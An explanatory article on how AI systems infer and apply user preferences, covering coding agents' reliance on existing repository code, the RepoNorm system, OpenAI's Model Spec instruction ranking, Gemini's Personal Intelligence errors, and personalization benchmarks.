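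Telling the agents the relevant preference raised their success rate on the later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. Encouraging them to ask about lasting preferences recovered at most 15.5% of that gain. The researchers deliberately chose preferences that a helpful agent would violate unless it knew about them, so the gap would probably be smaller for users with more ordinary tastes.

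## Existing code as a guide for coding agents

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, along with a history of changes. A coding agent that adds to a repository can see hundreds of choices that earlier programmers made, but seldom their reasons. Suppose every function returns identifiers as text. The team may have chosen text because JavaScript can't exactly represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. Or the first programmer may have liked text, and later programmers copied that choice.

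In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents treat precedents, meaning existing code that could serve as a model for new code. They ran 5,625 trials with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

### What agents do without a precedent

Most of the trials used a small task-management web service that the researchers built for the purpose. It has six endpoints, or addresses where other programs can request data or make changes. Three create, update and list tasks, and three do the same for projects. Each endpoint has its own file. The agent has to add an endpoint that returns a single task, including its identifier. The identifier can be a number, as in `"id": 1`, or text, as in `"id": "1"`, and the researchers' hidden tests accept both.

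In the first stage, the researchers deleted the six endpoint files, so the agents had no examples to follow. Every agent then returned a number in all 15 of its runs. The researchers tested five other choices in the same way, such as whether to name a field `project_id` or `projectId`. All four agents had the same default for each choice and used it in 359 of 360 runs. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the code. The service already stores identifiers as numbers, for example, so returning text takes an extra step.

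In the second stage, the researchers put the six files back. When all six used the opposite of the agents' default, the agents dropped the default in 359 of 360 runs. However, the request in this stage told them to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any. The test is realistic, since many projects give contributors the same advice. It shows that agents can recognize and follow a uniform convention when asked, but not whether they would look for one unprompted.

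### How many examples, and where

Real repositories are often inconsistent. To imitate this, Zhu and colleagues started with one pattern in all six files, then switched some of them to a second pattern. The table shows how often the agents' new endpoint used the second pattern, with about 60 runs for each choice.

| Choice | First pattern | Second pattern | Second pattern in 1 task file | In 2 task files | In all 3 task files | In all 3 project files |
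|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number | Text | 22% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` | 12% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Response | Plain | Wrapped in a "data" field | 0% | 7% | 78% | 0% |
| Yes-or-no field | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Errors | Handled on the spot | Passed to a central handler | 45% | 70% | 100% | 10% |
| Priority label | Chain of if-statements | Lookup table | 45% | 72% | 100% | 12% |
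| All six choices | | | 21% | 49% | 96% | 4% |

Three task files led to 96% adoption and three project files to only 4%, although both groups had the same number of examples. Even the 4% may overstate the project files' influence, because seven of those 13 runs involved the lookup table, which was the agents' own default.

Sonnet had the project files in view in all 45 runs where some of them used text identifiers, and it explicitly discussed the conflict in 22, so it had not simply overlooked them. The project files had some influence when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet wrapped its response in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files did so, and in all 15 when the project files did too.

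The placement of examples among the task files also mattered. When the create and update files returned text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol returned a number in all 15 runs. When the researchers moved the create file's example to the list file, keeping the total at two, GPT-6 Sol returned text in all 15 runs.

A single example in the right place could outweigh two elsewhere. Sonnet used `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when only the list file used it, but never when both the create and update files used it. Placement had a detectable effect in three of the four combinations of agent and choice that the researchers tested, all except Opus choosing an identifier format.

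### Written rules and code examples

In the third stage, all six files used the opposite of the pattern the developer now wanted, and the researchers varied how the request expressed that preference. Some requests included a written rule that identifiers should be returned as text and that this took precedence over the existing code. Others gave only a code example, `"id": str(task.id)`, which converts the identifier to text. The table shows how many runs out of 15 both passed the tests and used the pattern the developer wanted.

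| Guidance in the request | Sonnet, identifier | Sonnet, response | GPT-6 Sol, identifier | GPT-6 Sol, response | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code example | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 |
| Written rule | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 59 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the code example, because only the rule came with a statement of its priority. Zhu and colleagues did not test an example with the same statement, which might have done as well, or a rule without it, which might have done worse. Their explanation is that an example adds one more precedent to those in the repository, while a stated priority settles which to follow.

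In a separate experiment, agents followed a rule in 60 of 60 runs whether it was in the request or in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent's software loads automatically. Developers can therefore write such a rule once instead of repeating it in every request.

The researchers repeated parts of the study in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, agents followed the nearby files in all 945 runs that passed the tests and used a recognizable pattern. For wrapped responses, they did so in 355 of 417 runs, or 85%.

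That 85% overstates the effect of precedent, because in about half of the runs the nearby files left responses unwrapped, which agents do anyway. When the nearby files wrapped responses, agents also wrapped them in 148 of 210 runs (70%), but Sonnet did so in none of its 30 runs in the Go repository. A rule in the instruction file was much more reliable. Where the nearby files left responses unwrapped, adding the rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

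### Inference or imitation?

An agent that copies a number from a neighboring file may have inferred that the developer wants numbers, or it may only be continuing the text in front of it. Both lead to the same result when the existing code is uniform and up to date. The results differ when the code is a poor guide to what the developer wants, because only an agent that is inferring preferences would consider who wrote the code and why.

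The placement results rule out simple vote counting, because the file an example was in would make no difference to an agent that only counted examples. But they fit both explanations. The list endpoint is probably the most similar to the new one, since both only read tasks, while the other two change them. An agent might copy the most similar file without considering the developer. It might also reason that a team could have one convention for reading data and another for changing it, in which case the list file is the best evidence of which convention to follow. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list file had so much influence.

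Ignoring the project files can also be reasonable. If existing tasks have numeric identifiers, a new task endpoint should probably return numeric ones too, whatever the project endpoints do. In the experiments, the agents always had task files that either agreed or conflicted with the project files. An agent with only project files might have followed them.

Sonnet's response to the code example is harder to explain as inference. Nobody picked the existing files as examples for the agent, so the size principle gives them no extra weight. The developer did put the snippet in the request. Suppose six files with numbers have made an agent 95% sure that the developer wants a number. Suppose also that developers who want text would include this snippet half the time, and those who want a number would include it 1% of the time. The snippet favors text by 50 to 1, so the agent's belief that the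 developer wants text should rise from 5% to 72%.

These figures are guesses, but someone who wants a number has little reason to write code that turns it into text. Yet Sonnet returned a number in all 15 runs. In an earlier experiment, it returned text in 10 of 15 runs when only the list file returned text. An incidental example in a nearby file apparently influenced Sonnet more than one the developer had deliberately supplied, which looks more like imitation than inferring a preference. GPT-6 Sol followed the developer's snippet every time, so this weakness may be specific to Sonnet.

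A more direct test would keep the code the same and change what the agent knows about its origin. For example, the repository's history could show either that the team chose the numbers in the code after a long discussion or that an intern copied them from a tutorial. An agent that infers preferences should behave differently in the two cases.

### When to follow existing code

Zhu and colleagues measured which pattern agents chose and did not test which was better. The main argument for following precedent is that inconsistency causes errors. In many programming languages, the number 1 and the text "1" are not equal. If one endpoint returns task identifiers as numbers and another returns them as text, a program that compares them may treat the same task as two different tasks.

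Existing code may also solve a problem the agent doesn't know about. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, give an example from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. An existing function catches an error that certain malformed characters cause, repairs the text and tries again. An agent added a new way to process long texts in pieces but left out the repair. Its code passed all 18 tests but could fail on text that the old function handled. A comment explained the reason for this repair, but often there is no comment, and an agent that can't tell whether odd code is necessary has good reason to follow it.

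The argument against conforming to existing code is that a repository also contains decisions nobody would defend. If three endpoints don't check whether a user may see a project, a fourth that follows them has the same security hole. An agent that always follows precedent has the same status quo bias as a robot that infers its goals from the state of a room, and it reproduces mistakes along with good decisions.

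Old code can also reflect a style the team has abandoned. Suppose a team has decided to switch from numeric to text identifiers and has converted one of three task files. An agent that follows the majority then adds six endpoints, each in its own file, that return numeric identifiers. Eight of the nine files now use the old pattern, so the next agent will see stronger evidence for numeric identifiers, although the team still wants text.

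Code written by other agents is weaker evidence still. If an agent wrote the existing endpoints without instructions about identifiers, it almost certainly returned them as numbers, whether the developer preferred numbers or text, so the numbers are almost no evidence of the developer's preference. If the developer reviewed the code and left it unchanged, that provides a little more evidence, as with an untouched draft. Code from several different agents isn't much better evidence, because the four agents in this study had the same defaults. The pattern in such a repository may look like a firm convention even if no person chose it.

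Following uniform nearby code seems a good default for choices such as identifier format, where consistency matters more than which option the team picked. It is a bad default for security checks, or for anything the agent can see is wrong. When files use different patterns, their history may show which pattern is newer, and that matters more than how many files use each one.

### RepoNorm

RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, works out a repository's norms before an agent starts any task. Each norm has four parts: a rule, the files it covers, the condition under which it applies, and any exceptions. Some norms come from written sources such as contribution guides. RepoNorm infers others from the code, then checks them against the rest of the repository.

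One example comes from Jinja, a library for generating web pages and other text from templates. A language model notices that two functions, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. It proposes that every function that turns a list into a single value should do the same. RepoNorm then checks this hypothesis in several steps:

1. **Find the cases.** A program lists the functions that the rule might cover, and the model inspects them, or a sample if there are too many.
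2. **Look for counterexamples.** The functions `last`, `min` and `max` fit the rule. But `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list, and `join` returns empty text.
3. **Narrow the rule.** The model limits the rule to functions that select an item from the list, which leaves out `sum` and `join`, and checks it again.
4. **Discount copies.** `min` and `max` share the same underlying code, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.
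5. **Consult the history if necessary.** Jinja has a second version of `first` for programs that run asynchronously. When its developers moved that version into the same file as the ordinary one, they kept the undefined value. This supports the rule for both versions.
6. **Decide.** RepoNorm accepts the norm, rejects it or sets it aside for review.

The fourth step deals with a problem that also arises when a user makes a folder of ten summaries by copying the last file each time. RepoNorm uses the history only to supplement evidence from the current code, and can't accept or reject a norm based on the history alone. This is sensible, since an old change may reflect a practice the team has since dropped.

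RepoNorm writes the accepted norms, with the evidence for each, into files that the agent can consult. It labels each norm "required", "recommended" or "observed". A convention inferred only from code, like the one in Jinja, gets the weakest label, "observed", so an agent can tell it apart from a rule that the developers wrote down.

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six Python repositories. Three models attempted every task with and without its norms, and automated checks measured how many of the applicable norms each solution followed. Each cell in the table gives the figure without RepoNorm first, then the figure with it.

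| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms followed, average share | 66% → 73% | 64% → 69% | 58% → 63% |
| Norms for tests, documentation and style | 34% → 49% | 32% → 43% | 25% → 33% |
| Norms for how the program behaves | 96% → 96% | 95% → 94% | 88% → 90% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 60% → 69% | 45% → 52% | 31% → 36% |
| Tasks that passed the tests and followed every norm | 3% → 8% | 2% → 5% | 1% → 2% |

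RepoNorm's clearest gains were in the work that accompanies a code change, such as tests and documentation. In one Jinja task, an agent without RepoNorm passed all 171 functional checks but did not add the changelog entry that the contribution guide requires. The increases in functional success were not statistically significant. Even with RepoNorm, few solutions both worked and followed every norm.

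Explicit norms seem to help more than general information about a repository. The researchers also gave the models documentation from CodeWiki, a system that describes how a repository works, and overall compliance hardly changed. But they did not test RepoNorm's parts separately, so it is unclear how much of its benefit came from inferring conventions, from collecting rules that someone had already written, or from the history checks.

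RepoNorm also accepts norms so selectively that it misses most of the relevant ones. In a sample of 300 accepted norms, 86% were correct in every part. But the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 (22%) that the researchers had identified as relevant to the tasks. When another model reviewed the uncertain candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 53%, while accuracy fell to 75%.

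Mistakes in such a list could matter more than an agent's own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that agents almost always follow a written rule that takes priority over the code. If a developer copied a mistaken norm into an instruction file as such a rule, agents would probably follow it even where the code contradicted it. RepoNorm reduces this risk by keeping the evidence next to each norm. Some of the 14% of norms with errors may also still be useful, since one wrong detail was enough for a norm to be counted as having an error.

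### How OpenAI ranks explicit and implicit instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives priority to instructions from OpenAI, then to those from an application's developer, then to those from the user. If two instructions at the same level contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one.

The document also contains two kinds of defaults for when nobody has given an instruction. Only explicit instructions override "user-level" defaults. "Guideline-level" defaults can also be overridden by implicit instructions, which a model can infer from context, background knowledge or the user's history. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults for tone and style are guideline-level,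 while those for truthfulness and objectivity are user-level. An inferred preference can therefore make an answer shorter or more casual, but should not make it less truthful.

By this ranking, a pattern in existing code can settle a style question the developer has left open, but it can't override a request for text identifiers. A line in an instruction file is a harder case, because the *Model Spec* gives the contents of files no authority by default, with an exception where the user has implicitly delegated it. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the repository's AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments. The assistant should still judge how far to trust each file. An AGENTS.md file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads.

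The two kinds of instruction can also overlap. In the second stage of Zhu and colleagues' study, the request included an explicit instruction to follow existing conventions, but agents had to infer what those conventions were. They had good reason to follow a uniform pattern, but in a half-converted repository they still had to work out whether the convention was the old pattern or the new one.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking and the rule about which defaults implicit instructions can override stayed essentially the same. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarizes its advice as using context without overgeneralizing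 from it or letting it override the details of a request.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases, such as the half-converted repository. When a model finds instructions in files, the 2025 version recommends that it ask first if a mistake could have serious side effects, and otherwise make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. The same approach would suit conflicting precedents. An agent could write code that returns text, as the most recently changed file does, and tell the developer that the other files still return numbers.

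## Mail, photos and receipts in Google's Personal Intelligence

In January 2026, Google began letting its Gemini assistant draw on users' mail and photos, with their permission, through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Unlike the files in a code repository, which all belong to one project, a person's mail and photos range from work to other people's birthdays, and strangers wrote much of the mail.

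*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example from a tire shop. Gemini read the license plate number of the family's minivan from a photo and suggested tires for all-weather conditions, citing photos of road trips to Oklahoma. To suggest the tires, Gemini had to infer how the family uses the car, rather than just look up a fact as it did for the plate number.

### How Gemini chooses what to read

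Gemini 3, the model Google used at launch, could take in a million tokens at once, a limit called its context window. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of the feature, notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed this limit many times over. Google's solution is "context packing", in which the system finds information that seems relevant to a request, condenses it and puts it in the window.

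Suppose a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails to find the trip, then checks for past restaurant reservations to find out what the user likes. It can also consult photos, saved places, earlier chats, searches and YouTube history. The retrieval builds partly on the technique CIPHER uses to find similar documents.

This selection can leave out the evidence that would correct a mistake. A search for the user's taste in music might find a receipt for concert tickets but miss the message showing that the tickets were a gift. Venkatachary acknowledges that the system may miss relevant information or draw inaccurate inferences from what it has.

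App connections are off by default. Users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them at any time. They can also regenerate an answer without personalization or start a temporary chat that doesn't use it.

At launch, only paying subscribers in the United States could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. In March, Google began opening the feature to everyone in the country, according to Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users*. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) reports that the feature expanded to most of the world in April, but not to European markets.

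By November, Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* also listed Contacts and Google Wallet, which holds payment information. On November 23, Google began letting users connect Wallet to AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine. Schenck (2026) explains in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that AI Mode can read about a user's spending but cannot access the money.

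### The errors Google published

Woodward and Venkatachary list mistakes that Gemini may make with this material, but they do not say how often each one happens. The table gives six of these mistakes and the assumption that fails in each.

| What Gemini has | What it may do | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of photos of the user at a golf course | Assume the user loves golf | People go somewhere for the activity there |
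| A receipt for heavy metal concert tickets, bought for a brother | Suggest similar concerts to the user | The buyer wants the item for themselves |
| An order for a book that the user returned the next day | Recommend the next book in the series | An order is a completed purchase |
| Records of a relationship that has ended | Suggest an anniversary dinner | What was true before is still true |
| A correct inference that the user likes coffee shops | Plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops | An interest is relevant to every request |
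| The user's statement that they don't usually eat steak | Suggest a steakhouse a week later | A corrected mistake stays corrected |

The tickets reveal a preference for pleasing the brother. Other data may show this motive. According to Google's help page, Gemini can use contact information that includes birthdays, so the system could check whether anyone close to the user had a birthday soon after the purchase. That check only works if the system identifies relationships correctly, and Venkatachary reports that it sometimes mistakes a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend. Shared household accounts also make it unclear whose preferences the data reflect.

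The order for the book is accurate evidence that the user once wanted it. Before treating it as evidence that they want the sequel, Gemini should check for a later refund or cancellation. Even a refund wouldn't prove that the user disliked the book, because they may have ordered the wrong edition.

Separations are harder to detect, because there may be no message that announces one. A couple who separated last month after ten years together will have far more photos and bookings from the relationship than from the month since. If the system gives every item equal weight, it could keep suggesting anniversary dinners for years. It could give recent items more weight, but a lack of recent messages between partners is poor evidence of a separation, since people who live together have little reason to email each other.

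The coffee-shop itinerary is an example of over-personalization, which means applying an inferred preference to a request where it does not belong, even if the inference is correct. Google also calls this "tunnel vision". In another Google example, a user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks. More evidence about the user would not prevent these mistakes, because Gemini is right about the coffee and the marathon. It has to judge what the request is about, which several benchmarks now test.

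The steakhouse is a more serious failure because the user had told Gemini their preference, and an explicit statement should outweigh anything inferred from old restaurant bookings. Venkatachary says Gemini often misses corrections when a prompt is ambiguous. One possible reason is that a request for "somewhere nice for dinner" doesn't mention steak, so a search for related material may not find the correction. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, coding agents always followed a rule that their software loaded automatically from an instruction file. Gemini might overlook fewer corrections if it loaded them automatically too instead of searching for them, although a model can also ignore a rule it has loaded.

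### Golfer or parent of a golfer

In Woodward's golf example, a parent doesn't love golf but loves a son who plays it. Suppose the parent's account contains 300 photos from 20 outings to a golf course. Suppose also that, before seeing the photos, the system estimates that 10% of users play golf, 5% don't play but have a child who does, and 85% have no connection to the game.

The photos almost rule out the third explanation, since someone with no connection to golf would hardly ever go to a course 20 times. If a golfer and a golfer's parent are equally likely to take such photos, the photos don't help distinguish between them. The system should therefore assign a probability of 67% to the user being a golfer and 33% to the user being a golfer's parent, the same 2 to 1 ratio as before, and another 300 photos of the same kind would not change that ratio.

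If the system treats every photo as a separate observation, a tiny error in rating each one can lead to near certainty. Suppose it wrongly rates each photo as 1.05 times as likely to come from a golfer as from a parent. Over 300 photos, this multiplies to about 2.3 million to 1. If it counts the 20 outings instead, the same error multiplies to only 2.7 to 1. Even 20 may be too many, because the outings may all follow from one decision to sign the son up for Saturday lessons. The same problem arises when a user makes ten summaries by copying the previous file each time.

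Golf and the son always appear together, so it is hard to tell which one draws the parent. Occasions that separate them would help. If the parent also has hundreds of photos from the son's swimming meets, the son is more likely the draw. If the parent books a round alone while the son is at school, it is probably golf.

Photos can also help if they show who is playing. Suppose 80% of golfers with this many photos would have at least one of themselves with a club, compared with 10% of parents who don't play. Finding none would favor the parent explanation by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, and lower the probability that the user is a golfer from 67% to 31%.

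A booking for a solo round could reverse this conclusion. If half of golfers would have one in their mail, compared with 1% of parents who don't play, finding one favors the golfer explanation by 50 to 1 and raises its probability to 96%. Finding none favors the parent explanation by only about 2 to 1, since half of golfers wouldn't have one either.

Gemini doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. If the user asks for ideas for a weekend with their son, golf is a sensible suggestion under either one. If they want to plan a solo vacation, the two explanations lead to different suggestions, so it would be worth Gemini asking a short question.

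### Which inferences people accept

A correct inference can still be unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The researchers' software extracted facts from the messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the user feels pressure to work while ill.

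Each participant rated 12 inferences, except for one who rated 11, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of them because they stood out, and the software selected the rest because it had scored them as especially sensitive. The 90-minute sessions also included an interview and an exercise in which participants sketched who should have access to what.

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5. They generally reacted with more interest than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising.

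Some of the mistakes resemble those on Google's list. In the following three examples, the software ignored why the material was in the chat. It treated details from a job description that one participant had pasted in as facts about that person. Another participant had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the software inferred an interest in acting. A third complained that it had treated a single request as a lasting habit.

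Participants also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to have. Some used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to store anything about their families.

Comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and what it was about. The table gives average comfort from 1 to 5.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
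|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

The figures don't show whether participants objected more to the recipient or to the use, because each question combined the two. In interviews, participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others.

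They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, such as the interest in acting. Some were content to let the system keep a true inference they preferred to keep private, as long as nobody else could use it. Others wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task ended. An on-off switch for personalization doesn't let users treat these cases differently.

The participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI, and 18 people are too few to show how common these views are. The researchers' software made the inferences, so ChatGPT may not make the same ones. Reactions to inferences from mail and photos could be worse, because people typed their chats for an AI system to read, unlike their mail and photos.

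### Five days with a personalized model

Google DeepMind ran a much larger study of how personalization affects people. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version received no information about them, the memory version received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

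Participants rated both personalized versions as much more personalized than the control, but personalization had little effect on most of the main outcomes. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, at about the same rate. The groups also did not differ reliably in how much they regretted sharing information, or in how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance.

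Participants in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group did not show the same decline, and by the end it was about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable asking an expert than the control group was. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot with a file of survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser.

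Memory may lead people to reveal more. In the conversation logs, the number of personal details participants shared rose faster with the memory version, although these participants didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the overall average was not quite statistically significant. If the effect is real, users would give a system with memory more evidence about themselves without noticing.

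After the first session, both personalized groups were also less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But in that session the memory version had no earlier session to draw on, so it differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions could account for the effect in both groups.

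These mostly reassuring results are little evidence about the errors on Google's list, such as suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner. The chatbot used only what participants had told it and had no instructions to infer anything further. Akbulut and colleagues note that personalization from email archives or browsing histories might have different effects.

### Sensitive inferences

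Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. This restricts how Gemini uses the data, but Google warns on its help page that connected apps may still share information related to race, religion or health. Depending on a user's settings, the system also infers interests and relationships from Google Photos, partly by linking the user's face to locations and times. Weekly photos outside the same place of worship could reveal a user's religion even if the user has never mentioned it.

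A list of sensitive topics would miss many of the inferences people object to. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 participants explained why an accurate inference went too far. Twelve said it came from outside what they mainly used ChatGPT for, nine saw no need for the system to know it, and only five said the subject was sensitive. One participant was uncomfortable with inferences about unpublished research, which would be harmless for most people.

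Avoiding an error can also require a more intrusive inference. To tell a golfer from a golfer's parent, Gemini has to work out who the boy in the photos is. To stop suggesting anniversary dinners, it might have to infer a divorce. Participants were less comfortable with inferences about relationships than with those about interests. The system can sometimes avoid these inferences by doing less. If it suggests anniversary dinners only when asked, it doesn't need to know whether the couple is still together.

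If a user's "Keep Activity" setting is on, Google trains its models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses to answer requests. Google says it does not train directly on the user's Gmail inbox or the images in their Photos library, but the summary of a short email may be the email itself.

### Whether users can correct an inference

Showing an inference with its source should make some errors easy to find. A parent who reads "you love golf, based on 300 photos" will see what went wrong. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues could trace each inference to the messages behind it. They used these messages to judge whether the software had misread the context or invented something, and to decide what to correct or restrict. The study did not test whether their corrections would have improved later answers. Evidence can also sway people, as when participants in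 the study by Shang and colleagues changed their ratings of themselves.

Gemini tries to cite the connected material it used, and users can ask for more detail if it doesn't. In November 2026, Google introduced a "Memory summary", where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the feature is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) describes it as a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations, so an inference from golf photos might not appear there.

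A planned feature in Google Search comes closer to what the participants wanted. According to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), an icon below each personalized answer will show the context that AI Mode used, and the user can reply with a correction such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian". Users won't have to search through a settings page for the cause of a mistake, but they will still have to notice the mistake. An itinerary full of coffee shops is easy to notice, but users may never realize that Gemini left out some restaurants.

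The correction also has to last, and in the steak example it didn't. Google warns that changes to data in a connected app, such as deleting the source, may take days to affect Gemini, and the golfer's parent presumably wants to keep the photos. Disconnecting the app does not delete what is already in the user's Gemini activity.

Woodward suggests that the parent tell Gemini, "I don't like golf". That is true, but it doesn't explain the photos, and the parent will probably take more. It might also keep Gemini from suggesting golf clubs for the son's birthday. "I go to watch my son play" would be a better correction because it explains both the old photos and the new ones.

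## Tests of when an assistant should use or ignore an inferred preference

An assistant that plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops may have correctly inferred that the user likes coffee but applied that preference badly. Good personalization takes three abilities: inferring preferences from past conversations, applying them where they help, and leaving them out where they don't. Many benchmarks don't measure these abilities separately. If every request in a test calls for a stored preference, a model that uses stored preferences in every answer, even where they don't belong, can get a high score.

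### Inferring a preference from scattered hints

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether models can infer preferences. It simulated 1,000 people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks and rarely say what they like. For example, an email that a user wants help with may reveal what they eat. Later the user asks a question, and the model either writes an answer or picks from four reasonable ones, only one of which suits that user.

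In December 2025, versions of GPT-5 scored 40 to 55%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so the models' main difficulty was apparently interpreting the hints rather than finding them.

The models also seemed to rely on stereotypes. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 49% for preferences that fit the stereotype of someone like the user, 42% for neutral preferences, and 33% for preferences that contradicted it.

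Some drop of this kind is reasonable. Suppose 80% of people in a group like a certain food, and a user from that group writes an email containing a hint that people who dislike the food are three times as likely to give as people who like it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user likes the food fall from 4:1 to 4:3, which is still a probability of 57%. An accurate generalization about a group can therefore serve as a prior. But the resulting errors all affect people who differ from their group, and they must supply more evidence than others before the assistant infers their preferences correctly. If the generalization is false, or the assistant sticks to it despite clear evidence, the assistant is using it in place of evidence.

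The models were worst at distinguishing the user's preferences from other people's, succeeding 17.5% of the time. For instance, if a user pasted in a friend's message, the model might treat the friend's tastes as the user's.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, July 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 of the same preferences, using direct questions such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet answered over 99% correctly when the user had stated the preference. They got about 80% when a conversation had centered on closely related topics without naming the preference, and 56% and 49% when it had come up only in passing during some other task. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the questions were different, but passing hints were clearly still difficult.

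### Preferences assigned at random

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, designed a test in which stereotypes cannot help. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in how they write, such as enthusiasm, and a preference about the style of the answers they receive. A hidden random mapping connects the two. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers. In the next, they may dislike persuasive answers or care only about how elaborate an answer is. The researchers write this as

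p = C · a

where a lists the user's traits, C is the random mapping, and p lists the user's preferences. A language model rates how strongly an answer shows each quality, and the answer's score is the sum of these ratings multiplied by the user's preferences.

The random mapping also cancels the judge's biases. Suppose the judge gives every answer 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness. Users with a given trait are as likely to dislike persuasive answers as to like them, so an answer scores +8 as often as −8. An assistant that ignores the user therefore averages zero, however biased the judge is.

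This precaution is needed because judges can mistake the appearance of personalization for actual personalization. When the researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user, a judge rated its answers 1.78 for personalization, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers.

The most successful method was routing. A small classifier reads the user's past prompts, predicts which quality matters most to them, and adds a matching instruction to the model's prompt. With Qwen 3.5-27B, routing gave 1.79 users a better answer than the unpersonalized model did for every user it gave a worse one. The ratio was 2.88 when the system knew the user's true preference, and only about 1.17 when it retrieved information about similar users. The ratio for routing rose from 1.52 with one past conversation to 2.21 with four.

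The test still measures how well a classifier learns what a group prefers, which is narrower than learning about an individual. Nothing in an enthusiastic user's prompts shows that they want persuasive answers, so the classifier has to learn this from feedback on 4,000 other simulated users. It replaces a stereotype with an accurate generalization about the group, and it would fail for an enthusiastic user whose tastes differed from the group's.

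### Knowing a preference without acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni also tested whether models would act on the preferences they could recall. In one test, a user with a pollen allergy asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic without mentioning the allergy. GPT-5 judged whether the model's answer took the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model with no memory of the user.

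The best model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, acted on 16% when it had the whole history in its prompt. It acted on 55% when it used Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves them when needed. Storing a preference as a short fact seems to make it easier for a model to use as well as to find.

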